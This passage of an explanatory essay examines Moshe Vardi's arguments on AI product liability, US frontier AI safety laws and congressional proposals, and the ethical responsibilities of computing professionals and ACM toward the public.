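The hardest objection is that people often can't trace harm to its cause. An AI product may combine one company's model with another's software and a third's data, and even the developers may be unable to explain a particular output. This is Nissenbaum's problem of many hands. The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

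- a court can order the company to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible, and presumes a defect if it refuses;
- where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, though the company can rebut this;
- when several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them;
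- a company can't reduce its liability because a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage.

These rules answer much of the objection, but they keep a defence that could matter a great deal for AI. A company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Developers of systems that nobody fully understands may rely on this often. Countries may depart from the defence, and Reed Smith reported that Finland will continue to exclude it.

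Presumptions will not help with some of the harms Vardi worried about in 2023. If recommendation algorithms make neighbours distrust each other, or automation puts someone out of work, there may be no defective product and no injury that a court could value in money. Those problems need other laws, such as rules on data, competition or employment.

### Is advanced AI like a car or a nuclear weapon?

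Vardi was also one of three people in the study who raised the idea of putting advanced AI under the same kind of tight control as nuclear and biological weapons. Struckman and Kupiec say the three did so "with varying degrees of certainty" but do not say how certain Vardi was, so this does not show that it was his settled policy.

The idea fits poorly with the example of the car. Societies let almost any adult drive, tolerate many deaths and improve the rules as they learn from crashes. Governments try to keep nuclear and biological weapons from nearly everyone, because a single failure could be intolerable. Benjamin Rosman, another signatory, explained why AI might belong with those weapons. Developers normally release software, see what goes wrong and revise it, but with today's AI he saw a possible future "where you only have one shot at getting something right".

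Liability is also poorly suited to preventing catastrophes. No company could pay the damages for a disaster that killed millions, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it as little as it deters the nearly bankrupt firm in the worked example. Governments would have to prevent the disaster in advance, with licences, inspections or bans.

The two comparisons are compatible if they apply to different systems. A government can treat a recommendation algorithm like a car and a system that could help design a pathogen like a weapon. In both cases the state, not companies, sets the limits, which is the part of the argument Vardi cares about most. But this approach needs a line between the two kinds of system, and Vardi doesn't draw one in either column.

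It would also be hard to argue that weapons-style controls need not stifle innovation. Struckman and Kupiec expected them to severely slow both industrial and academic development. Vardi would have to rely instead on his blunter argument from 2019 that some innovation ought to be chilled.

### How US law deals with AI companies

California, New York and Illinois have taken a different approach, each passing a law aimed mainly at large frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most computationally demanding models and have annual revenue above $500 million. All three laws require these companies to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). California's law is already in force, and New York's and most of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

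Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028, the first such requirement in a US state AI law. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's requirements for its safety plan. Since the company writes the plan, it could pass the audit by following a weak one. Vardi's field has the same limitation, because a verifier can prove that a program meets a bad specification.

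These laws do little to make companies pay the people they harm. The Illinois and New York laws expressly rule out private lawsuits for violations, and in California the attorney general enforces the penalties. An injured person has to rely on ordinary liability law. In Illinois the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. The penalty is for breaking the law's requirements, regardless of the cost of the harm to others.

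Disclosure can still support liability, since a published plan or an incident report may help a claimant show what a company knew, but it can also replace liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would exempt frontier developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. That is close to the opposite of what Vardi wants, because a company that was merely careless could avoid paying damages by publishing these two documents.

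Members of Congress have made several proposals to restore liability. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help people who never agreed to a licence. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

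Other senators have discussed a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This test is closer to negligence than to strict liability. Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the same draft would override state AI laws, so it could remove some existing duties and add new ones.

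Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and are preparing bills on AI testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). They take control in January.

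## What does Vardi say companies and computing professionals owe the public?

Vardi thinks the big internet companies have an unethical business model, but he doesn't expect them to give it up voluntarily. He expects more from people who work in computing, who he thinks should consider how their work affects society and support the public good, even where the law lets them do otherwise. He developed these views in columns and talks between 2022 and 2025, and they partly contradict what he wrote in 2019.

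### Legal, profitable and unethical

Vardi opened his March 2022 column, *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior*, by noting that ethics had suddenly become popular. Facebook had donated millions of dollars for an AI ethics institute in Munich, and Google had committed to responsible AI. ACM now required award nominators to attest that, to their knowledge, the candidate had never violated its code of ethics. Meanwhile, several technology companies had become advertising companies, with AI as the underlying technology.

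Vardi compared the data collected under surveillance capitalism to grains that form a heap. A single search or click reveals very little about a person, but a company that collects them all can use machine learning to match the person with advertisements. He thought influence builds up in the same way, so people do not notice the total. If he is right, asking users for consent protects them poorly, because they agree to each small disclosure without seeing what it adds up to.

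Vardi called surveillance capitalism "perfectly legal, and enormously profitable", but unethical. He judged it by the opening of ACM's code of ethics, under which computing professionals should reflect on the wider impacts of their work, "consistently supporting the public good". He thought it would be extremely difficult to argue that it supports the public good.

Someone could defend surveillance capitalism by pointing out that advertising pays for search engines, maps and email that people use for free, including people who could not afford a subscription. Vardi later granted, in *Will AI Destroy the World Wide Web?* (August 2025), that the Web had a stable business model, with surveillance capitalism as its "one colossal flaw". But a defender would also have to address the word "consistently", since benefiting the public some of the time is not enough.

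Vardi complained that ACM's members had hardly discussed their relationship with these companies. The exception was ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, which suspended Google's sponsorship after two leading researchers left the company's ethical AI team. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the team, left abruptly in December 2020, after managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. Google then fired Margaret Mitchell. Despite the suspension, Google still supported the $1 million prize for the Turing Award, ACM's highest honour.

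Vardi asked ACM's members to discuss such ties openly, though he didn't ask ACM to give up the money. He also asked them to consider whether officers and technical leaders should be personally accountable for what their companies do.

This would be awkward in practice. Someone might want to nominate the chief scientist of a company that depends on targeted advertising. If Vardi is right that the business violates the code, the nominator can honestly sign ACM's statement only if they believe the chief scientist is not responsible for the business. Applied strictly, the rule could disqualify many well-known AI researchers. Despite his severe judgment, Vardi left the matter open and called only for "difficult and nuanced conversations".

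### Why he holds people responsible

In *How To Be An Ethical Technologist* (2023), the text of a talk, Vardi argued that we should expect ethical behaviour only from people, because profit drives companies and people build the machines. In his view, even a professor who has never worked in Silicon Valley is "part of Tech", because technology companies build on university research and hire university graduates.

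In a part of the talk called "Technology and Democracy", Vardi argues that computing helped to divide the United States. In his account, governments left more to the market from about 1980, and competition pushed manufacturers to automate. Computers destroyed many routine office and factory jobs and created highly skilled ones, so the middle of the labour market shrank and incomes grew further apart. Personalised news then showed people mostly what they already believed. This worsened a division that had begun in broadcasting after 1987, when US regulators abolished a rule requiring broadcasters to reflect differing viewpoints fairly. Economic and "cognitive" polarisation together produced political polarisation.

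The first part of this account has the best support, because Vardi cited data from the economist David Autor showing the shrinking middle in the United States and 16 EU countries. For the later steps, he relied mostly on the order of events. Governments also made some of the decisions he described, including the one about broadcasting, so the account supports regulation better than it supports blaming programmers.

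Vardi thought programmers had benefited from the change. In *Considering the Impact of Technology on Society*, an interview that *Communications* published in March 2023, he called the ACM community "the winners of this revolution". After one of his talks about automation and labour, a listener told him to stop giving such talks because they would be bad for funding.

Vardi suggested learning from the Amish, whose elders ask what a new technology will do to their community before they accept it. They reject cars because cars take people far from home. They allow mobile phones, which help people talk to each other, but not smartphones. Vardi wasn't sure computing could go that far, but he thought technologists could at least stop and ask the same question. He also asked what would happen if researchers built artificial general intelligence. At Rice he helped design an ethics course in which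 students write an essay on their own professional responsibility instead of taking a final exam.

The Amish have two advantages that computing lacks. They largely agree on how they want to live, and their elders can say no.

### Efficiency and the harm it did

Vardi's tone was much angrier in *Computing, You Have Blood on Your Hands!* (January 2024). He cited the surge of hate speech on Twitter after Elon Musk bought it and fired most of the staff who enforced its content rules. He also cited Amnesty International's accusation that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had "substantially contributed" to human rights violations against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. Amnesty said that Facebook's algorithms amplified anti-Rohingya content and that the company ignored pleas to curb it.

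His third example was the mental health of young Americans. The suicide rate among children aged 10 to 14 nearly tripled between 2007 and 2017. Vardi asked whether it was a coincidence that Apple released the iPhone in June 2007 and Facebook's iPhone app followed a year later.

The rise in suicides could have had other causes, since many things changed in that decade and few ten-year-olds had a smartphone in the early years. Facebook's internal documents, which the whistleblower Frances Haugen released in 2021, are better evidence that social media does harm. Employees had written that "we make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls", and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. So the company knew its products did harm, although the documents don't show how much of the rise in suicides social media caused.

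Vardi blamed an obsession with efficiency at the expense of resilience, the ability to withstand shocks. For example, if sharing a post takes some effort, a rumour spreads slowly and people have time to check it. A company that removes the effort speeds up rumours as much as harmless posts. Vardi also thought people had let a few enormous companies dominate the industry for the sake of efficiency. A bad decision by one of them can therefore affect billions of users.

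Vardi wanted "all computing professionals" to accept responsibility for the state of computing, partly because engineers care about efficiency. But this spreads the blame too thinly. A programmer who writes hospital scheduling software did nothing to the Rohingya, whereas a manager who ignored warnings from Myanmar may have done a great deal. Telling a whole profession that it is responsible worsens Nissenbaum's problem of "many hands".

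### What he took back in 2025

In 2019 Vardi wrote that if society finds the surveillance business model offensive, the remedy is laws and regulations, "rather than an ethics outrage". He returned to that sentence in *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis* (January 2025). He still thought he had been right to ask for laws, but said he had been wrong to deny that computing had an ethics crisis.

Vardi changed his view of the problem but still supports regulation, and his case for it holds because it never depended on people in computing behaving well. The two positions together are also more complete than the 2019 position alone, because laws can take decades to arrive, as they did with cars, and until then a company's behaviour depends partly on what its employees are willing to do.

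Vardi said he changed his mind because he had become much more anxious about the harm computing does and had come to think that people in the large technology companies were avoiding the subject. He now asked whether it is ethical to work for them. He accepted that profit can serve the public, but he saw no theoretical basis for believing that it always does. He thought most people would agree that working for a tobacco company is unethical, but he said the only reasonable answer for Big Tech was "It depends."

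Vardi's example was Uber under its former chief executive Travis Kalanick. *Wired* reported that the company skirted regulations and dismissed safety issues during that time. Vardi was sure that many employees did not know, but that many others knew and stayed. A whistleblower leaked the company's files only in 2022. Vardi concluded that Big Tech workers generally do not ask themselves hard questions, and that this was the ethics crisis he had previously denied.

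He stated this as his belief, without survey data or other figures. A user posted an extract from his column on the technology forum Slashdot under the title *Is It Ethical To Work For Big Tech?*, and one reader replied that many technology companies have vocal groups of employees who constantly push back and often get results. In 2026, after Vardi's column, the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were also asking a hard question about their own work.

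Vardi's answer, "It depends," also gives little help to someone with a job offer. The Uber example suggests that it depends on what employees know, and the tobacco example suggests that it depends on the product. Another Slashdot reader proposed a clearer test, which is whether harming customers is central to how the company makes money. In that reader's view, Facebook fails the test, while Dell and Red Hat pass even though people can use their products to do harm. This test fits Vardi's complaint about surveillance capitalism better than his own answer does.

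### How much can employees and ACM do?

Vardi did not say what employees should do if they decide that their company is harming the public. Several Slashdot readers raised practical difficulties that he left out, though most of the comments are pseudonymous and we can't infer from them how common each opinion is.

Some said that people have to earn a living. This is a good excuse for many workers but a weaker one for software developers at the richest companies. In 2023 Vardi said that his undergraduates' starting salaries in Silicon Valley were probably higher than an assistant professor's. Developers' position has since weakened. By July 2026 he was writing in Communications of the ACM that coding agents were changing software development and that technology companies were laying off developers by the tens of thousands. People who fear losing their jobs are less likely to object to what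 their employer does.

Others doubted that objecting would work. One reader wrote that quitting over something legal changes little, so it is better to campaign for new laws. Another pointed out that engineers in other fields often have formal responsibility for a project and the authority to stop it, while software developers have neither. Readers also recommended whistleblowing, but much of what Vardi objects to is legal, so there may be no offence to report. One wanted unions, arguing that executives can ignore a few employees more easily than a strike.

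Vardi had already accepted much of this. In July 2024 he wrote in Communications of the ACM that researchers acting individually could not address the AI community's concerns, just as individual actions could not address climate change. He had searched for the word "risk" in the call for papers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and found it only in a warning that some submissions "risk being removed without consideration".

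Vardi wanted a professional society to unite the AI community and take up the work of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which dissolved in 2013. Its founders organized in the early 1980s in response to a US plan for defence against nuclear missiles. They argued that nobody knew how to write software reliable enough for it, a claim computer scientists are well qualified to make. Norberto Patrignani, a former member who teaches computer ethics in Turin, wrote in reply to Vardi's column that he was ready to help restart the organization.

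ACM would be the obvious society to take this on, but it has little power over anyone's employer. People can write software without being members, so ACM can't stop them from practising, as a medical regulator can with doctors. It can refuse awards and sponsorship, but large companies can easily do without those.

James Larus, the current editor-in-chief of *Communications*, was even more pessimistic in a July 2026 editorial. He wrote that ACM had turned from a professional society into a publisher. In 2024 it earned $19.3 million of its $25.2 million revenue from its digital library and only $1.4 million from memberships. Its membership had stayed flat through three decades of rapid growth in computing, and he had not seen it mentioned in the recent debates about the future of AI. *Wither/Whither the ACM* (2026), a response to Larus and Vardi on the theoretical computer science blog Computational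 Complexity, agreed that ACM had not been a true professional society for a long time.

Even a stronger ACM would have to decide what the public good is. One Slashdot reader said that smokers enjoy smoking and that passengers get a lot of value from Uber. A retired defence engineer, who was proud of the work, had left ACM partly because it took positions members could not influence.

Vardi's July 2024 column cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers, who were also divided on whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, a question close to the one the pause letter raised. They did broadly agree that research on reducing AI's risks deserved a higher priority. So a professional society could probably speak for its members on that research, but would find it much harder to do so on a pause.

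### Drivers, mathematicians and a possible bubble

In his March 2025 column, *Homo Ratiocinator (Reckoning Human)*, Vardi wrote that Silicon Valley cared only about profit, and that people should build machines "to augment, not replace, human intelligence". He had already predicted in *The Atlantic* in October 2012 that by 2045 machines would be capable of "a very significant fraction" of human work, and perhaps all of it (quoted in IEEE Spectrum, 2013).

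The 2045 forecast has almost two decades left to run, but Vardi was wrong about which jobs would be affected first. In his 2023 talk, he still named driving as the next blow to working-class people. On 4 October 2026 he told Avi Blizovsky (2026), of the Israeli science site Hayadan, that he had expected drivers to be among the first to lose their jobs and mathematicians among the last. Self-driving cars have advanced more slowly than he expected, and young researchers in mathematical fields are already asking what their place will be. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks.

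One likely reason is that mistakes in mathematics do little harm. A system can try a thousand wrong proofs before it finds one that passes a check, while a self-driving car on a real road has to get nearly every decision right the first time. Vardi was well placed to see this, since he has spent his career on mechanical checking.

"We have disrupted ourselves," Vardi wrote of the computing profession in July 2026, after 20 doctoral students had made clear to him that they doubted their choice of subject. He asked how anyone would become a senior developer if the junior jobs disappeared. He also thought the public had begun to see the industry as evil. He wanted ACM to lead a conversation about the future of the profession, modelled on its 2005–2006 task force on the movement of jobs abroad. He told Blizovsky that he advises doctoral students to be flexible and agile.

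Vardi expects AI to have a much greater effect than the internet, but he also fears an investment bubble. He thinks companies are spending enormous sums without a business model that clearly justifies them, and that a crash could do serious economic damage. He said that he was no business expert and was relying partly on the financial press. AI could still have the effect he expects after a crash, just as the internet went on to change commerce and daily life after the dot-com bubble burst.

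He also asked which human problems the companies are trying to solve. He said he would gladly support a major effort to cure cancer if it used a reasonable amount of money and energy, and he wanted developers to find ways to build AI with fewer resources. He said Americans of different political views already oppose data centres near their homes. The neighbours notice the drawbacks now, while the benefits AI companies promise are general and in the future. The published interview does not mention the pause letter or a pause.
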